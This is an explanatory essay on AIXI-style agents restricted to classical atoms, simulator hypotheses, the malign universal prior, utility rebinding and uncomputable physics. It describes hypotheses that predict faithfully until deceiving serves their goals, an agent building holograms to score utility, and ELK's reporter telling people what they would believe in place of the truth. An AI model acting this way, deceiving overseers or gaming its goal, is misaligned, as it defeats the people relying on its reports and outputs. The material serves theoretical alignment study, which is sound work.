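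*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other agent we might build, even if we would not consider its beliefs correct. For prediction, the inequality is fairly reassuring. That reassurance does not extend to actions, even if the rewards are part of the percepts, because restricting the hypothesis class works like changing the universal machine. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show that such a change can alter what the agent expects from actions it never tries.

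A better language for hypotheses can make other hypotheses shorter, but it can't rule out simulators if it can express any computation, because a simulator is itself a computation. Arbital suggests a class that can express any computation but in which not every program counts as an explanation. Its example is dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe a world as variables that cause one another from one time step to the next. In such a network it makes sense to look for the cause of a picture of a diamond, whereas an arbitrary program has no particular place to look. The article acknowledges that this approach could also produce a simulator, if the only natural way for a network to represent the environment is to simulate some other program that represents it.

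### If the class has no working computers

The argument relies on several conditions, and the agent's beliefs depend on which one fails. First, the class must allow a computer. Arbital's assumptions make this very likely, because the simulated physics reproduces whatever the programmers have observed. Programmers with the physics of 1900, for example, would have seen clocks, telegraph relays and mechanical calculators. But a finite universe has room for only a finite memory, so its computers can run the real physics only up to some point.

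An agent that only watches might not need a computer in its hypothesis. If the prior penalises the length of the program that lays out the atoms, that program can calculate the real physics and place a stream of photons on course for the webcam in the right pattern. The hypothesis then doesn't need the bits that would specify a computer's layout. But the photons are already on their way when the agent acts, so they can't respond to its actions. To predict percepts that depend on actions, the hypothesised universe needs something that reacts to the agent, which in general means a computer.

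If every hypothesis in the class describes a world where computers can't exist, such as one where atoms pass through each other without interacting, then no hypothesis can simulate the real physics. The agent settles on whichever direct description is closest to the truth, and so believes in a classical world with coincidences it can't explain. It keeps losing bits on its predictions forever.

### If size is expensive

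The prior must penalize a hypothesis for the length of its description, not for the number of atoms it describes. At one bit per atom, a computer of $10^{30}$ atoms would incur a penalty of $10^{30}$ bits. With $d = 0.02$, the crossover would come after $5 \times 10^{31}$ percepts, which at 30 per second takes about four trillion times the age of our universe. It may never come if the computer needs more memory as the simulation runs, because the penalty then grows too. With this $d$, the simulator can gain on the direct account only if the computer grows by less than one atom per 50 percepts.

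The agent would then keep believing in a direct classical account and making the errors that follow from it. Penalizing hypotheses for each atom they contain would also distort the agent's beliefs about ordinary things. A real galaxy has a huge number of atoms, so a small room with lights on the ceiling would receive a much smaller penalty as an explanation of the night sky.

### If time is limited

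AIXI-atomic's limit on running time may exclude the simulator, because simulating quantum systems on a classical computer can be extremely slow. The general quantum state of $n$ particles with two possible states each takes $2^n$ numbers to write down, which is about $10^{15}$ for 50 particles and about $10^{90}$ for 300. A program can save memory by adding up the possible histories one at a time, but this still takes exponential time in general, so a limit on running time is more likely to exclude the simulator than a limit on memory.

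Perrier (2025), in *Quantum AIXI*, illustrates how much computation a classical simulation of quantum physics can require with boson sampling, an experiment that sends identical photons through a fixed optical network and records where they come out. Computing the probabilities of the output patterns is believed to be exponentially hard for classical computers. Perrier argues that in a world built around this experiment, no classical agent with a reasonable running time could get close to the best achievable reward, unless some standard conjectures about computation are false. He acknowledges that this applies to a narrow set of tasks. Classical approximations can be efficient when the parts of a quantum system are only weakly entangled, meaning that the correlations between them are limited. The agent may therefore need a lot of computation to simulate a few laboratory experiments, but very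 little for most of what a webcam records.

A prior can also penalize running time without setting a strict limit. If each doubling of the running time halves a hypothesis's weight, a simulation that takes $2^n$ steps is penalized as if its program were about $n$ bits longer. That penalty is negligible for a simulation of 300 particles but overwhelming for one that tracks every particle in a room.

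The bridging rule may also impose a deadline. If each percept corresponds to a thirtieth of a second in the outer universe, the atomic computer has a thirtieth of a second to calculate it. Making the computer larger adds little to its description, but signals take longer to cross a larger machine. The next percept depends on the agent's latest action, so the computer cannot start early without preparing for every possible sequence of actions. With two actions per step, there are more than $10^{15}$ sequences of 50 steps.

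If time limits rule out an exact simulator, the agent will probably believe that its observations come from a computer running an approximation. The computer might calculate the paths of light rays and the chemistry in a room, and use a simple random rule for each click of a detector. In the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one commenter warns that time limits usually rule out our own universe as a hypothesis because it is so inefficient to compute. Another replies that a predictor with limits on program length and running time still has a bound on its errors relative to every program within those limits, and that scientists also work with approximations. That bound does not guarantee that the hypotheses describe the world accurately.

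### If a cheaper device drives the sensors

The bridging rule uses only the photons that hit the webcam, so simulating a distant star does not improve a hypothesis's predictions unless the star affects those photons. A device that generates just the webcam's input might have a much shorter description than a computer that simulates all of physics.

Whether a simulator of the real physics is the best-fitting hypothesis depends on what the agent has observed. If the agent has spent a month watching an empty room, a device that shows a still picture of a room, with slow changes in brightness, would predict most frames well. If the agent can instead read books, operate telescopes and run chemical experiments, the device needs separate bits to describe the results of each, while a simulation of the universe derives many of them from the same few laws. The full simulation therefore becomes more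 competitive as the data become more varied.

Arbital's claim that the agent will believe in a simulator of quantum physics is therefore best read as a claim about the long run, assuming varied data and no tight limit on computing time. Before that, AIXI-atomic may believe in a world that extends only a few metres beyond its webcam, though the prediction bound still holds.

### Simulators with inhabitants

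So far the computer has been part of the hypothesised universe's initial layout, but inhabitants of that universe could have built it. In Arbital's example for ordinary AIXI, one of the programs in AIXI's class might simulate a large universe, find a superintelligent civilisation that evolved there, and motivate that civilisation to predict AIXI's next percept. Such a program might predict very well, but a simple inspection of it would reveal nothing about the real world.

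The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that inhabitants of this kind might deliberately influence anyone who uses the universal prior. He retells the argument as a story in the exchange *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A civilisation discovers that its physics is a very simple program, such as a Turing machine with 22 states. It concludes that it might exist only because someone in another universe is evaluating such programs as hypotheses. If it cares what happens in that universe, it can try to control the part of its own world that the program outputs. It works out which sequences important decision-makers are likely to be predicting and reproduces them. Once the program has gained enough weight, the civilisation can change the output whenever it chooses.

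Like the argument for AIXI-atomic, this one compares description lengths. The intended hypothesis consists of the real physics and a rule for reading off one particular camera. The rival consists of a simpler physics, a rule for reading its output, and the bits needed to single out this sequence among all those that the inhabitants produce. Christiano thinks the rival can be shorter, because the inhabitants can make their signal easy to read off. They also need to devote only a small share of their efforts to this. If they attempt it with a probability of 1%, the rival's description grows by only 7 bits.

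His critic objects that the inhabitants can't find out which part of their world the program prints. In the critic's example, a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. These instructions don't affect anything inside the simulated world, so inhabitants who know its physics perfectly still face $3^{80}$ equally likely possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The critic concludes that intelligence doesn't help them guess and that trying isn't worthwhile.

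Christiano replies that none of these $3^{80}$ rules would read off a camera either, because doing that takes many additional instructions. The relevant comparison is between the inhabitants' best signals and a camera that nobody designed to be easy for a program to read. The inhabitants can send signals in several ways at once, for example by producing the highest-energy events in their universe, arranging matter in star-sized clumps and building a quadrillion cameras. His example is a world that runs on the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Data on a hard drive in that world would be an irregular pattern of cells moving through the grid, and a program would need many extra instructions to read it. Inhabitants who knew the rules of the grid could choose a pattern that is much easier to read.

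He concedes that an old camera has two advantages, which he considers small. It appears earlier in history, and less is going on around it to interfere with a simple search rule. The critic's point about uncertainty is correct, but it also applies to the camera, so it doesn't settle which description is shorter.

Wyeth reports a version by Wei Dai in which the two universes have the same laws. Describing a real planet takes the laws, the starting conditions and a pointer to the planet, while describing a simulated copy takes the same laws, the starting conditions of the simulators' universe and a pointer to the simulation. If the two descriptions are about equally long, a trillion copies together have a trillion times the weight of the original, an advantage of about 40 bits. Wyeth reduces the comparison to whether the simulators' physics takes more bits to describe than a pointer to our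 planet. The simulation hypothesis can leave out part of that pointer because the simulators care only about places where someone makes decisions, while the direct hypothesis has to pick out a planet with life among all the stars and dust clouds.

He also lists many conditions that the simulators depend on. Their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late time could take many bits to specify. The inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care strongly about other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who have the same idea. Interventions also use up weight. If the simulators intervene only at moments with short descriptions, these moments become rare over time. For example, fewer than 2,048 moments can have a description of 10 bits or less. A predictor that keeps seeing such moments pass normally should therefore come to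 doubt that it is in a simulation of this kind, though Wyeth notes that this could take many years. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), which is that the inhabitants of a computable universe can't compute the universal prior. To control its predictions, they would have to understand it using far less computing power than it takes to run it. A reply to nostalgebraist argues that gaps this large in computing power are common, because algorithms for the same problem almost always differ greatly in efficiency. This is plausible if the inhabitants only need rough influence over the predictions, but less so if they need to predict exactly what an ideal agent would do.

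The convergence theorem does not determine when such hypotheses cause errors. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant points out that a program with its own goals could predict correctly until a false prediction would serve those goals. It could also make false predictions about actions that the agent is unlikely to take, which would never count against it. The second possibility is more serious for AIXI, as it is with dogmatic priors.

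In a related danger, which Arbital calls "Christiano's hack", distant superintelligences run many simulations of an AI. If the AI can't distinguish its own situation from the simulated ones, the most probable cause of its percepts may be whatever the simulators choose.

Inhabitants probably matter more when hypotheses are restricted to classical atoms. In AIXI's own class, hypotheses with inhabitants compete with a direct description of the real physics. In AIXI-atomic's class, every hypothesis that fully explains the quantum data and responds to actions needs a computer. Including that computer in the initial layout might take hundreds of thousands of bits. A universe that starts simply and evolves engineers who build the computer could have a shorter description, if classical atoms can produce engineers at all. Nobody has estimated these lengths well enough to determine which is shorter.

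David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), argues that Christiano's argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it. If he is right, changing the prior over programs wouldn't be enough to remove the problem.

### Putting quantum environments in the class

The most direct remedy for AIXI-atomic's false ontology is to add the missing physics to the class. Perrier attempts this for AIXI itself with a model called QAIXI. Its environments are quantum processes that a quantum Turing machine can generate. The agent can manipulate a quantum state or measure it, and each measurement gives an observation and also disturbs the state. The mixture is a weighted sum of density operators, which are matrices that encode the probabilities of the results of every possible measurement:

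$$\Xi_Q(a_{1:m}) = \sum_Q 2^{-K_Q(Q)}\, \rho_E^Q(a_{1:m})$$

Here $\rho_E^Q(a_{1:m})$ is the state that environment $Q$ reaches after actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, and $K_Q(Q)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal quantum machine approximate $Q$. The model reduces to ordinary AIXI if the agent uses only measurements that don't interfere with one another and the environments are correspondingly simple.

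The paper states a convergence theorem for this mixture, but describes its proof as an open question. The theorem assumes that the true environment has finite complexity, that its state doesn't change too erratically, and that the measurements are informative enough to tell states apart. Under these assumptions, it states that the expected divergence between the true state and the agent's belief falls at least as fast as $1/t$. The proof sketch shows only that the total reduction in divergence can't exceed the initial divergence. This would also be true of an agent that never learned anything, so the sketch doesn't establish the $1/t$ rate.

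Perrier does give a proof of a corollary about contextuality. Kochen and Specker showed that for certain sets of quantum measurements, one can't assign each measurement a fixed result that is independent of which others accompany it. According to the corollary, no quantum Turing machine can use such predetermined results to reproduce the true probabilities for every sequence of actions. This rules out hypotheses that assign results in this way, but not AIXI's environments, whose percept probabilities may depend on the whole sequence of actions, including which measurements the agent makes together.

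Classical hypotheses can reproduce the correlations between entangled particles that violate Bell's inequality, contrary to another of the paper's claims. Bell's theorem excludes only local models, in which the result at one detector can't depend on the setting of a distant one. In a standard game based on these correlations, two separated players win at most 75% of the time with a local strategy and about 85% with entangled particles. An ordinary program that has access to both settings can easily print results that win 85% of the time. AIXI's environments are allowed to do this because they only have to produce the agent's percepts. The atomic simulator can do it too, by calculating both results in one place before it displays them.

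For prediction, quantum environments add little to AIXI's original class. A classical computer can simulate a quantum Turing machine to any desired accuracy, given enough time, and the simulation program has a fixed length. By the same invariance argument, the quantum class's total advantage in log loss is at most about that length. The practical gain would be in computing time, if someone had a large enough quantum computer. Perrier says that QAIXI is impractical and that it is still unclear when it would have a quantum advantage.

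## What the agent pursues when its goals refer to objects inside a hypothesis

Two agents that believe the same simulator hypothesis can behave very differently if one agent's goal refers to percepts and the other's refers to objects in the hypothesised world. AIXI's reward is part of its percepts. Suppose a supervisor gives it a reward of 1 each time a machine in the laboratory makes a diamond. A hypothesis that describes the laboratory's quantum physics directly and one that describes a classical computer simulating the laboratory assign this reward the same probability after every action. AIXI therefore ranks its actions the same way under either hypothesis, and the contents of a hypothesis affect its choices only through the predictions.

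De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes goals of this kind as a way to avoid the problem of changing ontologies, because the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever the agent learns about physics. He still finds them unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. Arbital makes the same point with an example in which an agent that wants pictures of diamonds can build a device that takes control of its webcam and shows it pictures.

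### Counting diamond

The alternative is a goal about the world itself. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, poses the problem of writing a program that would, given vast computing power, create as much diamond as physically possible. He chose diamond because it has a precise definition, so any remaining difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values. The utility of a history is the total time that carbon atoms spend covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. An early version of the definition required three bonds, so the agent would have made graphite, in which each carbon atom is bonded to three others. The number was corrected after a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether it should be four.

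AIXI's own hypothesis class gives this definition nothing to work on. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs. We know the format of their output, but no general rule locates the carbon atoms in a program's working memory. AIXI-atomic avoids this obstacle because every one of its hypotheses is a system of classical atoms in a fixed format. In Arbital's illustration, a carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent then chooses

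$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid \text{history})\; \mathbf{E}_\nu[N \mid a]$$

where $N$ is this count over some time horizon. The agent plans as AIXI does, with this count in place of the reward.

This agent would maximise diamond in a world of classical atoms. In our world, the agent's weight shifts to a simulator hypothesis once it has seen enough quantum experiments. The utility function then counts diamond among the atoms of the outer universe, which make up the computer, the webcam and whatever surrounds them. A diamond in the simulated laboratory is a pattern of data in the computer's memory, and the function doesn't decode such patterns, so the simulated diamond isn't counted. If the memory itself is made of diamond, the function counts those atoms whatever data they store.

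The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that it supposes contains the computer. Arbital says that the resulting behaviour isn't obvious, but we can make a rough guess from the invented numbers for the simulator. If the agent's actions don't affect the amount of diamond in the outer universe under the most probable simulator hypothesis, that hypothesis adds the same amount to the expected utility of every action, so the agent's choice depends on less probable hypotheses.

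One of these is the direct account, in which the atoms around the agent are what they seem and the agent should make diamond in the ordinary way. But its weight halves relative to the simulator's every 50 percepts. Another is a simulator with an extra device that makes outer diamond whenever the agent's actions follow some simple pattern. If the device takes 50 bits to describe, this hypothesis keeps $2^{-50}$ of the plain simulator's weight forever, because both predict the same percepts. It overtakes the direct account 2,500 percepts after the plain simulator does (less than a minute and a half at 30 frames per second). Ten minutes after that, it has $2^{360}$ times the direct account's weight. The direct account then no longer influences the agent, unless the agent could make vastly more diamond under it.

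Other devices would destroy outer diamond in response to the same pattern, so the agent's behaviour depends on which devices have the shortest descriptions. None of these devices affects the webcam, so experience can't correct the agent's beliefs about them, and the agent would make diamond in our universe only by coincidence.

### Zero probability and constant utility

Arbital also describes this failure in terms of what the agent cares about. An agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in such universes but assigns them all the same utility. On this view, AIXI-atomic cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon atoms.

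The equivalence follows from a line of algebra. Let $w(Q)$ be the posterior weight of all quark universes and $w(A)$ that of all atomic ones, and let the two add to 1. The first agent leaves out the quark universes and calculates an expected utility $EU_1(a)$ over the atomic ones alone. The second includes both, but its utility function returns a constant $c$ for any quark universe. Its expected utility is

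$$EU_2(a) = w(Q)\,c + w(A)\,EU_1(a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, and $w(A)$ is positive, so both agents rank the actions in the same order.

In the following example, the last two columns give the number of diamond atoms each action would produce, as a chemist would count them.

| | Weight | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark universe | 0.999999 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Atomic universe X | 0.0000006 | 100 | 0 |
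| Atomic universe Y | 0.0000004 | 0 | 200 |

The first agent rescales the atomic weights to 0.6 and 0.4. It expects 60 from action 1 and 80 from action 2, so it takes action 2. The second agent, with $c = 0$, expects 0.00006 and 0.00008 and also takes action 2. It is almost certain of the right physics, but its choice depends only on the atomic hypotheses, which have a combined probability of one in a million. An agent that valued diamond in the quark universe would expect about 1,000 from action 1 and would take action 1.

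The result also holds for multi-step plans, because no plan changes which kind of universe the agent is in, and Bayes' rule changes the ratios among the atomic hypotheses in the same way for both agents. The constant can differ between quark universes, as long as no action affects it. Choices depend only on the product of weight and utility, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether the agent lacks the belief or the preference.

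However, the two agents are only guaranteed to choose the same action if the whole utility is constant on quark universes. Suppose both also care about electricity, and their percepts show that action 2 uses one unit more than action 1. The first agent still prefers action 2, by 79 to 60. For the second, the extra electricity counts against action 2 in every universe, while the extra diamond is worth only 0.00002, so it switches to action 1. So adding even a small percept-based term to the goal can make the two agents choose differently.

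The second agent already has hypotheses about quarks, so its designers could repair it by giving it a utility function that counts nuclei with six protons. The first agent would also need new hypotheses.

### Rebinding the goal

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned nuclear physics would probably decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep wanting diamonds. What Arbital calls the utility rebinding problem is the task of making an agent do the same.

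The new ontology can force choices that the old goal didn't settle. An agent whose original hypotheses have no neutrons has no view on whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning someone we should care about a great deal. If we knew only typical people and typical objects, we wouldn't need to define "person" in more detail. Once we redefine it in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities, the new definition implies an answer about chimpanzees. A rule for translating goals therefore contains some value judgements, whether or not its designer intended them.

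Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that people have treated several different problems as one. Some changes of ontology alter the level of detail, as when atoms turn out to have parts. Others keep the level of detail but change the context, as when a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. A goal may also turn out to refer to nothing, like the goal of finding one's sister when one has no sister. Translating such a goal doesn't help, because no accurate model contains an object for it to refer to.

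### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposed an explicit procedure for translating an agent's goal from one small model to another. His example of the general problem is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can't evaluate its goal until it has translated the goal into the new model's terms.

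In his setting, an ontology is a model with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol $x$, and the hidden state changes at random with the transition probabilities in a matrix $T^x$. The agent then receives a sensor symbol, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor symbol in the new state. The sets of motor and sensor symbols are fixed.

Write $O_0$ for the old model, on which the programmer has defined a utility function $u$, and $O_1$ for the new one. The method looks for a map $\varphi$ that converts each new state $j$ into a probability distribution over old states $i$. The translated utility is then an average:

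$$u_1(j) = \sum_i \varphi_{ij}\, u(i)$$

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have exactly the same structure, the map should match them state for state, and if they are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so. To achieve this, de Blanc also looks for a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones, and tries to make each model able to simulate the other. For example, one can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model with $\varphi$, applying the action there, and translating the result back with $\psi$. The best pair of maps minimises the total error

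$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi\big)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between corresponding columns, added up over the columns. (The formula printed in the paper applies one map too many in the two sensor terms. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

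In the test case, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by hill climbing, making small changes that reduced the error. Different starting points led to different solutions. In the best of ten runs, $\varphi$ translated each end of the new corridor as the same end of the old one, and each square next to an end as the old square next to that end. It translated the new middle square as the old second square with probability 0.503 and as the old third square with probability 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as hoped.

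The fit is far from perfect, though. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the five squares and steps right. In the old model, this corresponds to starting in the second or third square with about equal probability and moving to the third square or the right end. Translating back with $\psi$ gives probabilities of about 0.50 for the right end, 0.36 for the fourth square and 0.14 for the middle. The agent is actually certain to be in the fourth square, so this case adds about 1 nat to the total error.

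The goal in this example is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four squares, the new utilities would be 1 for the fourth square and about 0.5 for the middle one, so the agent would go to the fourth square. A person who had meant "two steps from the left wall" would disagree with this reading of the goal, though it may be a sensible one.

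De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that large models would make it computationally intractable. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, or new sensors and motors. He suggests that in practice a programmer might define a family of possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on. This would not help AIXI-atomic, because its hypothesis class contains no quantum model.

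A more serious limitation is that the error measures only how well the models predict transitions and sensor symbols. Suppose the old model has two states, a diamond in a box and an empty box, which produce different camera images. The new model adds a third state, a hologram of a diamond, which produces the same image as a real one. If $\varphi$ translated the hologram as an empty box, it would predict the wrong image with certainty and the error would be infinite. The best map therefore translates it as a diamond, which gives the hologram the full utility of a diamond. An agent that looks for the easiest way to obtain that utility would then make holograms. One bad translation may be enough, because the agent searches for whichever states score highest.

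### Hypotheses that designers can inspect

Arbital proposes making the hypotheses easier to read. The hoped-for hypothesis language would describe a world in terms of objects, the causal relations between them, and categories of similar objects. If the best-fitting hypothesis already had a category for diamond, say category 803,844, the designers would only have to find it in a list whose format they knew.

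The designers could find it by description, using a program that searches the hypothesis for things made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, each joined to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern. They could rerun the program whenever the agent changed its model. But this description, which Arbital gives in terms of unnamed smaller parts, fits only carbon-12. It excludes every other isotope that Yudkowsky's definition includes, such as carbon-13, which makes up roughly 1% of natural carbon.

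The designers could instead show the agent labelled pictures and tell it to maximise whatever causes the pictures labelled "diamond". This requires hypotheses in which the agent can trace causes, and even then a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the diamond itself, the light that travelled from it to the camera, the pressure deep in the Earth that formed it, and the laws of physics. Several sets of labelled examples might narrow the answer down to the diamond, but they would also have to exclude every other sparkling white object that the agent could make more easily. The method is also vulnerable to Christiano's hack, because distant simulators could become the most probable cause of the pictures.

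The third proposal is a model with several levels. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane, about atoms when doing chemistry and about nuclei when designing a reactor. If the goal referred to diamond at a high level, as a hard sparkling material, the agent might keep that concept while revising its account of what diamond is made of. Arbital reports that nobody had yet proposed a way to do probability theory with such models, even with unlimited computing power. It suggests starting with two levels. Agents with limited computing power would need such models well before they made discoveries in physics, because they would often change how they represent diamonds to save computation.

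An agent that is unsure how to translate its goal could ask its programmers. But it then has to find the programmers in its new model, and if its goal describes them as made of carbon atoms, it has to translate that description too.

### Goals that nobody writes by hand

A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the difficulty arises only from the diamond example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's model of the world. The commenter thinks everyone agrees that this approach won't work for real goals, and that it is almost as obvious that it won't work for diamond. In the commenter's view, an agent that learned what "programmer" means from its percepts could use the same learning process to find the programmers after a change in its physics. The commenter later reported that Nick Bostrom had independently raised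 a similar objection, and that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, when pressed, gave a subtler, unpublished justification for the problem.

Paul Christiano wrote in a comment on *Diamond maximizer* that he was sceptical that the diamond problem is much easier than the one people really care about.

The Arbital article supports part of the objection, because it presents AIXI-atomic as a reason not to write utility functions by hand. The disagreement is about whether learning the goal would remove the problem. Pärnpuu argues that the problem doesn't depend on how one builds the agent. If the agent can improve its model of the world and we want it to keep producing the same results, something has to connect the goal to each new model. Pärnpuu says this was not yet a practical problem in 2016, because programmers could make the connection by hand. The commenter would presumably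 reply that an agent able to learn concepts makes the connection as part of ordinary learning. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem, but considers "rebinding" a strange way to describe it.

The later report *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a version of the hologram problem with labelled examples in place of a hand-written utility function. In its "SmartVault" example, an AI system guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show, and a second part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The designers don't specify how the predictor represents diamonds. They train the reporter on cases that people can judge. A reporter that found the diamond in the predictor's model would answer these questions correctly, but so would one that worked out what a person watching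 the video would believe. The two give different answers if a thief replaces the diamond and feeds false pictures to the camera.

One attempt to prove that no general solution exists requires a method of finding reporters that never answer yes when the truth is no, and that correctly answer yes in at least one case the training examples don't cover. Each new yes is then a reliable label, so one can add it to the training examples, find another reporter and repeat. If this continued without limit, a finite set of human answers would settle cases far stranger than any the people had considered, even though their answers contained no information about how to extend their concepts to those cases.

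Suppose a surgical robot could replace every molecule in a dog with its mirror image. The dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To know that the change matters for the dog but not for the diamond, a reporter needs some information about why people value each.

The attempt did not produce a proof. Critics replied that a reporter may be allowed to call a case ambiguous, so the process could stop after adding only cases with clear answers. An agent protecting a diamond could then restrict itself to plans in which the diamond is unambiguously safe. This relies on the reporter recognising ambiguous cases, which would be hard with the dog, because someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would find nothing wrong with its organs, even after it had died.

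## Physics that no program can compute

A simulator hypothesis can correct AIXI-atomic's predictions only because some program can simulate the real physics. If the real physics is uncomputable, such a program may not exist, and even AIXI's own class may not contain the true environment. Discussions of this case usually focus on two hypothetical objects, a halting oracle and a printed copy of Chaitin's constant.

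### Halting oracles and Chaitin's constant

Some programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly sort all programs into these two groups. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code, then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Whatever H outputs about P is wrong. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that gives the right answer for every program, by means that no program can imitate.

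Such a device would be very useful to mathematicians. A short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew whether this program halts would know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Chaitin's constant, written $\Omega$ and named after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, contains the same information in one number. Take a universal machine whose programs mark their own ends, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. $\Omega$ is the probability that it eventually halts:

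$$\Omega = \sum_{p \text{ halts}} 2^{-|p|}$$

The first $n$ binary digits of $\Omega$ determine which programs of up to $n$ bits halt. If $\Omega$ begins 0.1101, for example, it lies between 13/16 and 14/16. We can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever a program $p$ halts. The total eventually reaches 13/16. Any program of four bits or fewer that is still running will then never halt, because it would add at least 1/16 and push the total above $\Omega$. *The Omega Man*, a magazine article about Chaitin, claims that a few thousand digits would be enough to solve most open problems in mathematics, though the running total would take absurdly long to reach the required value.

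No program can print all the digits of $\Omega$, because a program that had them could solve the halting problem. The digits are also random in the strong sense that any program that prints the first $n$ of them is at least $n - c$ bits long, for some fixed constant $c$. So even the universal mixture beats blind guessing by at most a fixed number of bits in total, however many digits it predicts.

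### The aliens' box

The objection to Solomonoff's prior comes from Wei Dai's *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), a post to a mailing list. Dai imagines aliens who tell us that some physical laws are uncomputable, and offer to sell us sealed boxes that work as halting oracles and answer one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of, and it never fails, so many people come to believe the aliens. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its beliefs follow the universal prior, which gives halting oracles a probability of zero, so it attributes the sample's record to "pure chance". Dai concludes that the universal prior doesn't fully capture what we mean by induction, since enough evidence could persuade people that uncomputable phenomena exist.

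The AI's zero probability is correct for its prior, but its appeal to chance is wrong. Suppose the scientists ask only about programs of up to 1,000 bits. There are $2^{1001} - 1$ of these, of which some number $k$ halt. A program that contains the number $k$ can run them all in parallel, wait until $k$ have halted, and conclude that the rest never will. It therefore answers every question about these programs as a true oracle would. Writing $k$ down takes 1,001 bits. If the rest of the program takes 500 bits, the regret bound limits the mixture's total loss on the box's answers to about 1,500 bits, in whatever order the questions come. The mixture can therefore give the box's actual answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most about 1,500 times, or two months' worth of questions at one an hour, even though there are more than $10^{301}$ programs to ask about.

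The class contains a version of this program for every possible value of $k$, so nobody needs to know $k$ in advance. A version whose number is too large runs forever without printing an answer. If the number is too small, the program wrongly classifies some slow programs as endless, and it is ruled out when the box gives a different answer about one of them. For any limit $L$, the class contains the hypothesis that the box is right about every program of up to $L$ bits, which takes roughly $L$ bits to specify. The class does not contain the hypothesis that the box is right about programs of every length.

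People couldn't verify more than this either, because for any finite series of tests, some large enough ordinary computation would pass. Ben Goertzel, replying to Dai on the mailing list, argued that a finite mind has no evidence that could distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable within certain resources", and so should give the two the same probability. Hal Finney (2005) wondered how well anyone could test the box, particularly if there were a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Dai answered that testers could still choose a solution first and build a hard random problem around it. That would expose a crude fake, but a box that passed might still be just a very fast computer.

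### A sheet with a thousand digits

Another version of the objection replaces the box with a sheet of paper. The aliens print what they claim are the first thousand binary digits of $\Omega$. We quickly verify a few digits, and later generations slowly verify more. People would grow more confident in the rest of the sheet. According to the objection, a Solomonoff predictor would still give each further digit a 50% chance of being correct, no matter how many had already been verified, because the digits of $\Omega$ are random.

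This is true only if the predictor hasn't seen the sheet, in which case the people simply have more information. If the sheet is among its percepts, then its class contains programs that predict that each verified digit will match the one on the sheet. Such a program doesn't compute $\Omega$. It copies earlier percepts. Suppose its description is $c$ bits longer than that of a rival program that treats the verified digits as coin flips. The copying program gives each matching digit a probability of 1 and the rival gives it 1/2, so the odds in favour of copying double with every match:

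$$\text{odds after } n \text{ matches} = 2^{\,n-c}$$

After $c + 10$ matches, the odds favor copying by 1,024 to 1. If $c$ is 100, this happens at the 110th digit, and the predictor then expects the remaining 890 digits to match too.

A person would probably be convinced before seeing 110 matches, but people have already seen many printed tables that turned out to be accurate. A predictor with similar experience would already have moved weight to programs that predict observations will match printed tables, so its effective $c$ would be much smaller.

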